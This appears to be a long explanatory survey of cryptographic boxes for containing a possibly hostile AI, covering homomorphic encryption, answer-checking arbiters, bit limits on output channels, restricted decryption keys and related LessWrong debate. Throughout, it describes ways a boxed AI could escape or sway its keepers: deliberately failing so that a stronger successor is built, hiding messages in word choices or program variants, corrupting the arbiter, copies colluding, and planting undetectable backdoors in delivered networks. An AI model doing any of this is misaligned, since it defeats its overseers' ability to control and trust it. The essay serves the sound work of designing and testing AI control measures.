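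An AI therefore can't discover by introspection whether it is running under encryption. CKKS is a partial exception because, unlike exact schemes, it introduces rounding errors, which a program might notice by doing a long calculation whose exact answer it knew. Peterpiper, in *All of Peterpiper's Comments + Replies*, claims that an encrypted AI "doesn't know if it is captured". This is right about direct evidence, but an AI that has read about cryptographic boxes could still suspect that it was in one.

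That claim came up in defence of a proposed emergency stop. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* suggests dividing the key among several custodians, enough of whom must cooperate to exchange readable data with the AI. If the AI misbehaves, they destroy their pieces, ideally leaving it unable to understand or manipulate the world. Destroying the secret key would make the AI's outputs unreadable, but the AI would keep everything it had already learned as long as the host kept running it. A host with an ordinary public key could also keep supplying new data. One critic added that the custodians can only notice misbehaviour by reading decrypted material, so they would be exposed to the AI anyway.

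### Knowledge and influence

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes limiting the influence its encrypted AI, Hal, has on the outside world, but not what Hal can learn about it. Hal can have any information, because it may need to learn a great deal about the world before it can design a friendly AI. The security argument still works because the attacker in the guessing game can write any information into the two programs.

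The AI's knowledge starts to matter once people decrypt any of its output. An AI that understands people can write a more persuasive message. Even when an AI can only choose between a pass and a fail, knowing about its makers may affect its choice. One of Christiano's readers suggested that Hal might deliberately fail, expecting its makers to try again with a similar AI that had more computing power and so a better chance of achieving Hal's goals. Hal could hardly think of this without some idea of who had built it and why.

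Several readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, doubted that the method in Trask's tutorial would help control an AI. One argued that the danger comes from an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and that hiding the effects of its outputs from it would not correct the goal. The same reader granted that one possible benefit was limiting the AI to the inputs people wanted it to have. Someone replied that this was the whole advantage, because an AI that could not read its sensors without the key could not tell whether an action served its goal.

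An encrypted AI can still read any sensor data that people feed it so that it can do its job. Leaving the sensors disconnected prevents this, but that works whether or not the AI is encrypted. The AI can also learn from its training feedback. As Trask explains, a network cannot learn without an error signal that shows whether its predictions were too high or too low. The AI can learn something about what its makers want from that signal.

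Another reader expected a superintelligence to talk its way out or escape by an unforeseen route. Someone replied that the box might hold an AI with severely stunted social skills, provided that nobody gave it the key unasked and that it could not break its own encryption. The last condition deserves attention because AI systems are now finding new attacks on ciphers. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses two found by the company's model Claude Mythos, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES. Neither HAWK nor AES is a homomorphic scheme, and breaking the cipher from inside would not by itself let the AI out. Stunted social skills would have to come from how people trained the AI, because encrypting a network removes nothing it has learned about people.

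A more sympathetic reader valued the tutorial as a way to stop others from stealing or altering a model, but thought it was not really about control.

### Three AIs in the same box

Suppose the same host runs three equally capable AIs under the same encryption that differ only in what people have given them.

An AI trained on the public internet knows what people are like, which companies build AI and how computers and ciphers work. It can use the latest events mentioned in its training data to estimate when its makers collected that data. Christiano's post and Trask's tutorial are on the web, so it may have read the plans for its own box. It could not prove that it was confined, but a question with an automatically checkable answer, a fixed output length and the lack of any reply would all fit what it had read. It would know just as much if its makers trained it in plaintext and encrypted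 it afterwards.

The second AI has seen only one narrow set of data, such as Trask's film reviews. His small network could learn little from them beyond which words go with praise. A far more capable learner could learn a great deal from 24,000 reviews, including English grammar, what frightens people, how families work and how people picture an evil machine. It could also tell from the labels that somebody wanted to sort opinions. Scientific measurements reveal less, though perhaps more than their makers intend. For example, a telescope on the ground can't observe faint stars by day, and an AI might infer from the regular gaps in the records that its makers live on a rotating planet. Such an AI might guess that somebody had selected its data, but it would have little reason to suspect that it was confined or encrypted.

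The third AI receives only a formal problem, such as finding the two prime factors of 8,051. The problem gives it no evidence that humans exist, but it might still reason that somebody set the problem and could check an answer more easily than find one. If it can inspect its own code, it could also learn about its makers' habits from the programming language and design. It could notice limits on its memory and number of steps, but every computer has limits, so it could not infer from them that anyone was afraid of it.

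### Choosing the inputs

The three AIs differ in what they know because people chose different inputs for them. This choice works as a safeguard only if it covers training as well as the final question. The first AI would still know what it learned from the internet even if it were given a problem in pure arithmetic. The key holder would also have to encrypt all the inputs in advance and make sure the host added nothing. To prevent an AI from building up knowledge over several tasks, the host can keep a copy of the AI's encrypted starting state and begin each task from it.

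An AI that knows little about the outside world is less useful. Hal's task was to design an AI that treats people well, and an AI that knows nothing about people is poorly suited to that. In the comments on his post, Christiano described a more modest use, in which the AI is given some physical data and asked for a short program that predicts it, and an arbiter reports only whether the AI found one. Another reader proposed splitting large problems into parts whose solutions a computer could verify securely, and someone replied that such parts were likely to be rare. Even where they exist, people would need an AI that could solve them without broad training, whereas today's most capable models learn from enormous collections of human writing.

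Encryption helps prevent an AI that knows little about the outside world from learning more. An ordinary program can often read the computer's clock, time its own memory accesses to detect other programs, or exploit a bug to open files it wasn't meant to see. A program under homomorphic encryption can do none of this by itself, because the host runs a fixed circuit that returns no measurements of the machine. The AI can still draw new conclusions from the data it has, so before encrypting that data, its makers have to judge what a very capable reader could infer from it.

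## What a decrypted answer can still do

Encryption stops protecting people from a message once the key holder has decrypted it. Their safety then depends on how freely the AI could choose the message and on what they do after reading it. The number of answers the arbiter would accept sets an upper limit on the AI's freedom to choose.

### Counting the AI's choices

Suppose M different answers would pass. The AI can send any one of them, or it can send something that fails, and all failures look the same to the key holder. It therefore chooses among M + 1 outcomes, and one run carries at most

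log₂(M + 1) bits.

A bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. The formula gives an upper limit, which an AI reaches only if it can find all the acceptable answers and chooses among them to signal something.

In the earlier factoring example, the arbiter accepts only the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller first. M is 1, so the limit is log₂ 2, or one bit. The answer, 83 and 97, takes fourteen binary digits to write down, but the question determines all of them. Small lapses in the arbiter raise the limit quickly. If it allowed up to fifteen leading zeros on each number, 16 × 16 = 256 versions of the same answer would pass, and the AI could send about eight bits.

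Now suppose people ask for a program, and the arbiter accepts any program that does the job. Suppose also that the program has 40 places where either of two forms works equally well, such as a + b or b + a. M is then 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and the limit is about 40 bits. That is enough to encode eight letters of a 32-letter alphabet in a program that works perfectly. The writer of a real program can also choose the names, the order of the parts and the method, so 40 bits is a low estimate.

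The arbiter can reduce this freedom by rewriting the answer before anyone decrypts it. If it puts every such pair into alphabetical order, all the versions become identical, and the limit falls from 40 bits to one bit. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano describes an arbiter that destroys the AI's original message and releases only a transformed version. Rewriting removes only the kinds of variation that the arbiter's designers thought of.

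### Repeated runs and retries

Over k runs, the limit grows to k·log₂(M + 1) bits. A thousand factoring problems allow a thousand bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text. If the host starts every run from the same encrypted state, the copies of the AI can't pass information to one another, but they may still be able to send a message together. Each copy could work out the same message and send one digit of it, if it could tell from its question which digit to send.

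The limit is much lower if people stop for good at the first failure, as Christiano's protocol requires. If each run has only one acceptable answer, a thousand runs have 1,001 possible histories, because the failure can come at any run or never. The AI can therefore send about ten bits in total.

People who badly want an answer will be tempted to keep trying until something passes. One reader of Christiano's post warned that an AI limited to yes or no still has too much power over people who need a yes. Retrying also gives a faulty arbiter more chances to make a mistake. If each new AI has an independent 1% chance of producing something harmful that passes, the probability that at least one of a hundred does so is 63%.

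Another reader compared the AI to an inventor whom a dictator has locked up and ordered to build a superweapon. The inventor stalls, shows impressive prototypes and asks for more resources. Replies pointed out that an AI in a cryptographic box can't do this, because its keepers see no prototypes and can't tell whether it is working.

### An arbiter that people can verify

Several readers expected a superintelligence to corrupt the arbiter. One imagined it creating abnormal conditions that made the arbiter break down and pass on whatever the AI wanted, and asked whether Christiano planned to fit diodes that would burn out after a single bit. Christiano compared the AI to a prisoner who pushes one slip of paper of an agreed length out of a cage and is dead before the censor reads it. His rule was "don't make an arbiter more powerful than you can verify", and he thought arbiters simple enough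 to verify in 2010 were already useful.

A reader suggested adding more arbiters. If two arbiters each have an exploitable flaw with probability 0.5, and their flaws are unrelated, the probability that an AI can fool both is 0.25. The reader thought it might be even lower, because the same string has to fool both. If the two arbiters expected programming languages with incompatible grammars, anything that hijacked one would crash the other. Someone objected that nobody could know the flaws were unrelated. Using different languages is a reasonable defence against hijacking, but it doesn't help if both arbiters correctly apply the same mistaken test, and writing a correct test is the hard part for most of the questions people would like to ask an AI.

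### Taking the choice of answer away from the AI

Many useful problems have more than one acceptable answer. In a follow-up post of 20 December, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), Christiano looked for a way to get a single answer to such a problem without letting the AI choose it. He represented the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle. The genie can speak only through a filter, and it would rather be released into another world than destroyed. Its owner can conjure as many new genies as needed.

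The simplest filter, which releases a message only if it solves the problem, can still release something dangerous. A valid proof might also contain an encoded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. So Christiano made the filter report only whether the genie had found a solution. The filter accepts messages for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that time ends, so that the genie can't signal through timing.

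The owner can then rebuild a solution from yes-or-no reports. Suppose the acceptable answers are 011, 101 and 110. The owner asks a new genie each time:

1. Can you find an answer with one digit? No. With two? No. With three? Yes.
2. Can you find one that begins with 0? Yes.
3. With 00? No, so it must begin with 01.
4. With 010? No, so the answer is 011.

This takes two questions per digit. The owner ends up with the shortest answer, or the first in order if several are equally short, and no genie has picked it. A genie can't fake a yes, because the filter requires a solution. It can lie only by withholding one, so the owner destroys every genie that produces a no and releases those that produce a yes.

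Christiano also sketched a faster method for long answers. The owner adds random conditions, such as requiring a random selection of the answer's digits to contain an even number of ones. Each condition rules out about half of the remaining answers, so about log₂ N conditions reduce N possible answers to one or two. The owner finds the right length and number of conditions by repeated halving, which takes about 80 questions for an answer a trillion digits long. The last genie then sends the whole answer, and only one message will pass.

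Both methods depend on the genies being honest. In the small example, if the second-stage genie hides its solution, the search ends at 101 instead of 011. In the faster method, genies that keep saying no can make the owner settle for too few conditions, which leaves the last genie free to choose among an enormous number of answers.

Christiano argued that each genie cares most about its own release and so has no reason to sacrifice itself for the others. Readers replied that the genies could all reason alike and follow a joint plan, such as steering the search to the first proof that contains a harmful message. A genie might commit to the plan before knowing whether it would have to die for it. Christiano tried to rule this out by assuming that a genie valued its own release above anything its successors could gain. He later wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all", crediting remarks by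 the readers Wei Dai and cousin_it.

The retraction is about the AI's motives and doesn't change the bit count. If a question already has only one acceptable answer, the one-bit limit holds regardless of those motives or how well the AI's copies cooperate.

### What a computer can check today

The arbiter needs a test that a computer can run without human judgement. Such tests exist for some outputs, but none of them checks everything.

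| Output | What a computer can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | That they are prime and multiply to the number | What people will use them for |
| A timetable | That it breaks none of the stated rules | Whether someone forgot a rule |
| A formal proof | That every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| A program with a proof that it meets a specification | That the proof is valid | Any behaviour the specification leaves out |
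| A drug design | How well a model predicts it will bind to its target | What it does in the body |
| A plan or an essay | Its length and format | Whether it is true, wise or manipulative |

Mathematics is the best case. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and AI systems now write proofs in this form too. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a fixed set of rules. The kernel uses no information about who found the proof or how, so it can check a proof from an untrusted AI.

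Christiano's readers had already argued over whether such a checker could withstand a hostile superintelligence. One thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem made a secure checker impossible. According to the theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. This limits programs that search for proofs, but a checker only has to confirm the steps of a finished proof, which another reader described as almost trivial.

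Bugs in the checker are a more serious worry. One reader first estimated that good software has about one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after looking at the evidence. At that rate, a 2,000-line checker would contain 0.2 errors on average. Few errors would let a false proof through, but an AI needs to find only one that does. Using several independently written checkers and formally proving the checker correct would reduce the risk.

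A correct proof checker can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose people want a proof that every object of a certain kind is safe, but a mistake in the definition means that no object is of that kind. The formal statement is then true and has a one-line proof. An AI trying to pass the check without doing the work would look for such mistakes, so people should write the statement and all its definitions themselves and leave only the proof to the AI.

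There are also many ways to write a long proof, so decrypting all of one would give the AI a wide channel. The arbiter can instead release a single bit indicating whether the kernel accepted the proof. People then learn that the theorem is true without seeing the proof's reasons or methods, and mathematicians often care more about the reasons. A reader of Christiano's follow-up asked what anyone could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that they couldn't do by assuming it. The reply was that great proofs usually bring new methods. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made major progress on a deeper conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

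### Certifying a mind built by an enemy

Hal's original task was to produce a friendly AI, and the arbiter was to certify it. In the first comment on Christiano's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, objected that this plan would be useful only if people could prove a mind friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it, could build a hostile superintelligence, and couldn't yet build a friendly AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely.

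His reason was that the proofs he had in mind were for an AI that well-meaning people build in a fairly simple form and that then rewrites itself a billion times. The proofs would preserve the builders' good intentions through those changes. A finished mind from a hostile source would have no such intentions to preserve, and he expected that certifying one would take considerably stronger methods.

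Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how powerful it is to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language for stating what friendliness is, but they could leave finding the proof in that language to something far cleverer than they are. Another comment added that verifying a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Christiano also argued that any theory of friendliness would provide a test for at least some programs. Under Yudkowsky's own approach, Hal could hand over a program with the list of steps that turn a known friendly program into it, and the arbiter would confirm that each step was of an approved kind. The arbiter could safely reject many good programs but must never accept a bad one, since Hal would be searching for a bad program that passes the test.

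One of Yudkowsky's supporters argued that anyone who understood intelligence and friendliness well enough to run the test could build a friendly AI without Hal. Similarly, nobody designed space suits for horses, because people who could reach the moon could also build electric rovers. The reply was that Yudkowsky himself had argued for years that friendliness is a much narrower target than intelligence, so people might well learn to build an AI long before they learned to build a safe one.

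Christiano is right that checking an answer can be far easier than finding one, as the factoring example shows. But the arbiter for factoring works because anyone can state in one line what counts as a correct answer, and nobody has done this for friendliness. Christiano conceded that defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. One reader thought the difficulty was in "choosing the axioms" rather than proving the theorems, and wouldn't have trusted a textbook on friendliness even from well-meaning human experts.

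### Backdoors in trained models

If Hal's successor were a neural network, like today's leading AI systems, the arbiter would have to judge a long list of numbers. Later work in cryptography suggests that inspecting and testing those numbers can't rule out a deliberate trap.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate network but plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

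The first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever decision the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two networks differ. Someone who studied the network's structure might still notice the signature checker.

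The second construction withstands that too. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and whose last layer is trained. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any application reverses the decision. Telling these numbers from random ones would require solving the kind of lattice problem that protects homomorphic encryption.

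An arbiter that runs any feasible test on the numbers in such a network will therefore pass the backdoored version about as often as the honest one. It can reject both or demand more evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. They add that this suits a company that provides only computing power, and that the problem is much harder when the company also provides expertise. Expertise is the reason for consulting Hal. Some further training by the customer might not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build networks that such training doesn't change. Adding random noise to every input would disable a backdoor that depends on small alterations, unless its builder had expected the noise and used larger alterations.

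The dishonest company keeps the secret key and can use the backdoor later, but the host deletes Hal, so a valid signature would have to leave the box by some other route. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, which Hal could spread over thirteen programs with 40 free bits each. Somebody would still have to feed the signature to the network. Hal could avoid this by choosing a trigger that will occur by itself, such as a date, but testers are more likely to find that kind of trigger.

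*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which Christiano co-wrote, examines when it is possible to defend against a backdoor if the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for kinds of function rich enough to support obfuscation.

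*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can act only through the labels on training examples. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the network the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker planted an easy secret rule and the defender recovered it, but with a hard rule neither did better than chance. This result doesn't protect the arbiter, because Hal would write the network's numbers directly, a method Kaneko's proof doesn't cover.

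### Filtering ordinary text

People might settle for a looser arbiter that lets through any prose that looks harmless. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model it examines.

The proof uses the random choices a language model makes as it writes. At each point, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and random digits decide which word it uses. A malicious model can take those digits from an encrypted message instead. Since a good ciphertext looks random, the resulting text looks just like the honest model's. Anyone who knows the honest model's probabilities can work back from the words to the digits, but recovers only the ciphertext.

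The key to that ciphertext is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve. In a tiny example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, so the maker divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. When the number is hundreds of digits long instead, only the maker knows its factors, and cryptographers believe that everyone else must do all the squarings in order.

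Ball and colleagues set the number of squarings so high that no feasible filter can finish them. Their definition of harm then relies on an idealised judge that represents how the world responds to the text. The judge solves the puzzle and counts the text as harmful because of the message inside. This is a weak point when applying the theorem to a box, because a message that no feasible computer can read can't persuade a person or instruct a machine. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct for their related results on filtering prompts are contrived, but they point out that flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network.

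The simpler part of the construction is more worrying for a box, because it needs no puzzle. An AI could hide a message in its choice of words for an accomplice who already had the key, and the text would look like ordinary prose to the filter. The paper also proves that a filter that rewords prompts may still fail to remove hidden instructions, provided that the hiding method survives that kind of rewording.

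All these messages are hidden in the freedom that log₂(M + 1) measures. Prose gives a writer much of this freedom, and an arbiter that accepts ordinary prose has to allow it. The sorted factors of 8,051 leave no word choices that could hide a message. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem therefore counts against using a cryptographic box for advice or essays, but hardly against using one for factoring.

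### When a correct answer does harm

The formula measures how much the AI can choose, but an answer can do damage even if the AI chose almost nothing. Christiano's follow-up post gives the example of a cure for cancer. If nearly every substance that passed the test for a cure also wiped out humanity, even an unbiased choice among them would end in disaster. An arbiter that checks only whether a molecule kills tumour cells will not detect that it kills other cells too.

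Sometimes the requested answer is itself dangerous. The security of RSA encryption depends on a certain large number being hard to factor. An AI that returned the factors of such a number would have sent one bit by the formula, but whoever received them could read everything encrypted with the matching public key. Improving the arbiter would not prevent this, because the arbiter worked correctly. Whoever chooses the questions has to judge what the answers would make possible, and the encryption does not help with that judgment.

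### How many bits are too many

Christiano favored a single-bit answer because people can consider everything the AI might do with one bit. He was much more afraid of long messages. When a reader proposed, apparently half in mockery, that the AI, Hal, write a textbook on how to build a friendly AI, Christiano called it absurd to let a human read an unconstrained text by such a system. Passing the book through several generations of researchers, each writing a new one for the next, didn't reassure him, because a book that took over its reader's mind could make that reader write another like it.

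Someone else doubted that text and diagrams on a printed page, read slowly, could reliably take over anyone's mind, and suggested testing the book on volunteers. Someone replied that people have already written books with that kind of power, namely bibles. Another worry was that the book might contain one well-disguised error that led its readers to build an unfriendly AI, without manipulating them in any other way.

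Nobody in these exchanges named a number of bits at which messages become dangerous, and there may not be one, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer. Forty bits hidden in a program have no effect if nobody looks for them, and a single bit could decide whether a company starts making a drug. Two possible outcomes are still easier to prepare for than a trillion, because people can write down beforehand what they will do in each case and ask outsiders to look for mistakes. Each further question makes this harder, since 80 yes-or-no answers have more possible combinations than anyone could examine.

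## Limiting what the secret key can open

Counting the bits in an approved answer is only useful if people decrypt nothing else. But an ordinary secret key can decrypt any ciphertext made with the matching public key, including an answer that the arbiter rejected and, if the host kept a copy, everything in the AI's memory. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that a curious key holder might decrypt a rejected answer. Christiano agreed that this was a problem, and hoped that people would one day be able to destroy the original key and keep a reduced one that could decrypt only a legitimate output. No encryption scheme came with such a key, but he was confident that cryptographers could devise one if they took an interest. Several tools could now limit decryption in this way in principle, though their designers mostly had other uses in mind.

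### Splitting the key

The most practical tool requires several people to agree before the secret key can be used, though the key can still open everything it could before. In threshold FHE, n people each hold a piece of the key. Any m of them can decrypt a ciphertext together, while fewer than m learn nothing about it. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 LessWrong post that argues cryptographic boxes are far too expensive to build, suggests giving the pieces to representatives of different nations or institutions, who would decrypt the AI only after it passed its safety tests. These people could also run the computers, or a separate group could. Two groups are harder to coordinate, but it is harder for one party to control them both.

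A common way to split the key is Shamir secret sharing. To make a 3-of-5 key, a dealer picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret and tells each of the five holders the parabola's height at a different nonzero point. Any three holders can reconstruct the parabola and read off the secret, because three points determine a parabola. Two holders cannot rule out any value, because for every possible secret there is exactly one parabola through their two points.

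The earlier learning-with-errors example used the secrets x = 3 and y = 5, on a clock with 17 hours. The dealer might use 3 + 2z + z² for x and 5 + z + 3z² for y, and give holder number z both values. The true value of 2x + 7y is 7 on this clock. Encrypting a 1 adds an error of 1 and half the clock face (8), so the published value is 16. Someone with the whole key would subtract 7 from 16 and get 9, which is near the half-way mark. The five holders instead put their own pieces into the equation.

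| Holder | Piece of x | Piece of y | 2 × piece of x + 7 × piece of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The last column holds the partial decryptions. Anyone who collects the first three can open the ciphertext, without anyone assembling the key, by computing 3 × 7 − 3 × 2 + 9 = 24, which is 7 on this clock. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 are public and depend only on which holders took part.

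In real schemes, each holder adds a small random error to each partial decryption. Without it, each partial decryption would be an exact equation about the holder's pieces, and a few of these would reveal the pieces. The toy clock is too small for these errors, and even in full-sized schemes they are hard to get right. Cho, Kim and Lee, in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, found a flaw in the security proof of a 2018 design by Dan Boneh and colleagues. All the errors in that design are multiples of one known number. For some values of m and n, an attacker with m − 1 pieces can therefore work out the error in the ciphertext itself, which leaves an exact equation about the whole key. After enough decryptions, the attacker can solve for the key by ordinary elimination. Cho and colleagues also give a correction that works in theory, but they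 show that it can still fail with common FHE software unless the host reduces the noise after every addition.

Threshold FHE is nevertheless usable today. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) adds it to almost any FHE scheme except CKKS. When any 16 of 512 holders are enough to decrypt, a public preparation step takes half a second, each holder's work takes 3.7 milliseconds, and combining the results takes half a millisecond. The holders don't have to be online at the same time. The security proof also covers an attacker who obtains some honest holders' partial decryptions of a secret message, but too few to open it. Earlier definitions for threshold FHE left this case out. Companies such as Zama and Fhenix are building similar systems for private blockchain transactions, in which a committee decrypts only selected results, such as the final price in an auction.

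*Tulva* relies on a trusted dealer who creates the whole key and must delete it afterwards. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites avoid this by building a public key together, and each keeps a secret piece that the others never see. All three must take part in every decryption. The coefficients from their encrypted analysis of cancer data all matched those from the unencrypted analysis to within two trillionths.

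### A 3-of-5 key for one proof

Suppose five institutions hold a 3-of-5 key, and a host runs an AI that searches for a formal proof of a theorem. The circuit multiplies every digit of the AI's answer by the arbiter's verdict, so the final ciphertext contains the proof if the answer passes and only zeros if it fails. The institutions agree to decrypt only that ciphertext.

Two dishonest holders cannot open anything, even if the host gives them every ciphertext it has. They also cannot block the release by refusing to help, because the other three holders are enough. They can, however, change the result by lying. In the table above, suppose holder 1 reports 11 instead of 7 and holder 2 reports 9 instead of 2. Any three of the first four reports then combine to give 15. Subtracting 15 from 16 leaves 1, so the digit decrypts to 0 instead of 1. The first four holders appear to agree, so holder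 5, who told the truth, looks like the liar. The two dishonest holders can do this without knowing anyone else's pieces. To prevent it, the group can require each holder to prove that they used the right pieces, without revealing them.

Three dishonest holders together have the full power of the original key. With the host's help, they can read a rejected proof or the AI's entire memory, and they can do it privately, so the other two may never find out. They can also block the release, since the other two cannot decrypt alone. With a 4-of-5 key, misuse would take four dishonest holders, but any two could block the release.

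Honest holders must also guard against a host that sends them the AI's unchecked answer instead of the circuit's result. Besides comparing results from several hosts, they can demand a proof of correct evaluation, a short string showing that the host ran the agreed circuit on the agreed ciphertexts. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the run.

### A key for one function

Functional encryption restricts what a key can reveal. A functional key for f, applied to an encryption of x, reveals f(x) and nothing else about x. For a box, x would be the AI's code and the question put to it. The function f would run the AI, apply the arbiter, and return either the approved answer or zeros, so even a curious key holder would learn only that output.

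One construction starts from FHE. Whoever holds the functional key evaluates f on the encrypted x, just as the host does in an ordinary box, and gets a ciphertext of f(x). A garbled circuit then lets them decrypt this one ciphertext without having the FHE secret key. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains how garbled circuits work. The maker of the circuit gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses the labels on each gate's inputs to encrypt the labels on its output. For an AND gate, this produces four encrypted entries in shuffled order. Three contain the output label for 0, and the fourth, which only the two input labels for 1 can open, contains the output label for 1. Someone with one label for each input can open one entry and use the label inside it at the next gate. They don't learn which bits these labels stand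 for, and only the last gates give readable bits.

In functional encryption, the garbled circuit carries out FHE decryption. The person encrypting x supplies the labels for the digits of the secret key, and these labels reveal nothing by themselves. The reader also needs one label for each digit of the ciphertext of f(x), so the person encrypting x encrypts both possible labels for every digit with attribute-based encryption. If evaluating f puts a 0 in a given place, the functional key decrypts the label for 0 there. Otherwise, it decrypts the label for 1. The reader gets labels only for the ciphertext of f(x), so they can't use the garbled circuit to decrypt a ciphertext of the AI's memory.

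A garbled circuit is safe for only one set of inputs. Someone who gets both labels for a wire can run the circuit on other ciphertexts, and the circuit usually loses its secrecy. A second functional key for a different f would supply those extra labels, so this construction allows only one key, which is enough for a box with a single purpose.

Someone still has to make the functional key, and the master key they use could also make a key for f(x) = x, which would decrypt everything. Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues (2026), in *Homomorphic Functional Encryption*, call the person with the master key a central point of trust and use homomorphic encryption to reduce reliance on that person. The maker of a box could also issue one functional key and then erase the master key, but others would have to trust that it was erased.

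Functional encryption for a whole AI is far out of reach. *MachinaIO*, a 2025 project proposal by Sora and Enrico, cites timings for a step that could be the main bottleneck in a recent scheme. The step took 0.64 seconds for a circuit of 127 gates in seven layers, and 9.4 seconds for one of 1,023 gates in ten layers. A large language model needs billions of multiplications to write one word.

### Releasing an answer in return for a proof

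Witness encryption locks a message with a problem instead of a key. Anyone who has a solution can open the message. For example, if the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, anyone who knows 83 and 97 can open it. If the problem has no solution, the message stays secret. The sender doesn't have to know the solution, or even whether one exists.

Locking the FHE secret key itself with witness encryption would be a mistake, because the first person with a solution would get a key that opens everything. The sender could instead lock the labels of a garbled decryption circuit. The label for 0 in a given position would open for anyone with a proof that the agreed computation produced a 0 there. However, false short proofs of correct evaluation do exist, and such proofs are secure only because false ones are too hard to find. The basic guarantee of witness encryption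 covers only problems with no solution, so this design needs the stronger assumption that nobody can open a message without knowing a solution.

Obfuscation would be a more direct way to build Christiano's reduced key, and it wouldn't require a committee that stays honest and online. The obfuscated program contains the FHE secret key, takes a ciphertext and a proof of correct evaluation, and decrypts the ciphertext only if the proof is valid. Sora and Enrico note that designers need to obfuscate only the proof check and the decryption, since the host does the rest of the work under FHE.

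Because of Barak and colleagues' impossibility result, designers rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same outputs are hard to tell apart. This guarantee doesn't obviously hide a key inside a program. One solution is to run the computation twice, under two unrelated keys, and require the program to check a proof that both ciphertexts came from the same computation. The program then gives the same output whichever key it contains, so nobody can tell which one is inside. Cryptographers can use this to argue that both encryptions remain secure.

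In June 2025, Sora and Enrico reported that their software could obfuscate programs with only a few bits of input. A release program would have to check proofs of more than 10 kilobytes, or over 80,000 bits. Their security proof also requires some settings to double with every extra bit of input. They planned to ignore this requirement until they had a product, since smaller settings don't automatically make an attack possible. In the 2026 roadmap on its *Machina iO* page, PSE, the Ethereum research group that runs the project, plans to support inputs of at least 64 bits and start on proof checking, which would also give a practical form of witness encryption. The page lists the roadmap as 10% complete.

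The mathematical foundations are also unsettled. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) write in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the constructions based on well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) add that all the lattice-based alternatives rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Nobody could responsibly use obfuscation to release an AI's answers in 2026. Still, in May of that year PSE announced a four-part series on "circuit-specific decryption keys for FHE", which sounds much like what Christiano hoped for.

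### Limiting the number of uses

A committee can count its decryptions and stop at a set limit. A restricted key implemented as software can't enforce such a limit, because anyone can copy it. If an obfuscated program releases one bit about the AI's answer to any question, a host that asks a thousand questions may receive a thousand bits. The program also can't shut down permanently after the first failure, because a fresh copy has no record of earlier failures.

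The maker can reduce the problem by building into the program a fingerprint of the encrypted AI and of one encrypted question. Repeating the run then gives the same answer. But any choice left to the host reopens the leak. For example, if the host can set the number of steps, it can find out when the AI stopped, as it could with the hourly checks described earlier.

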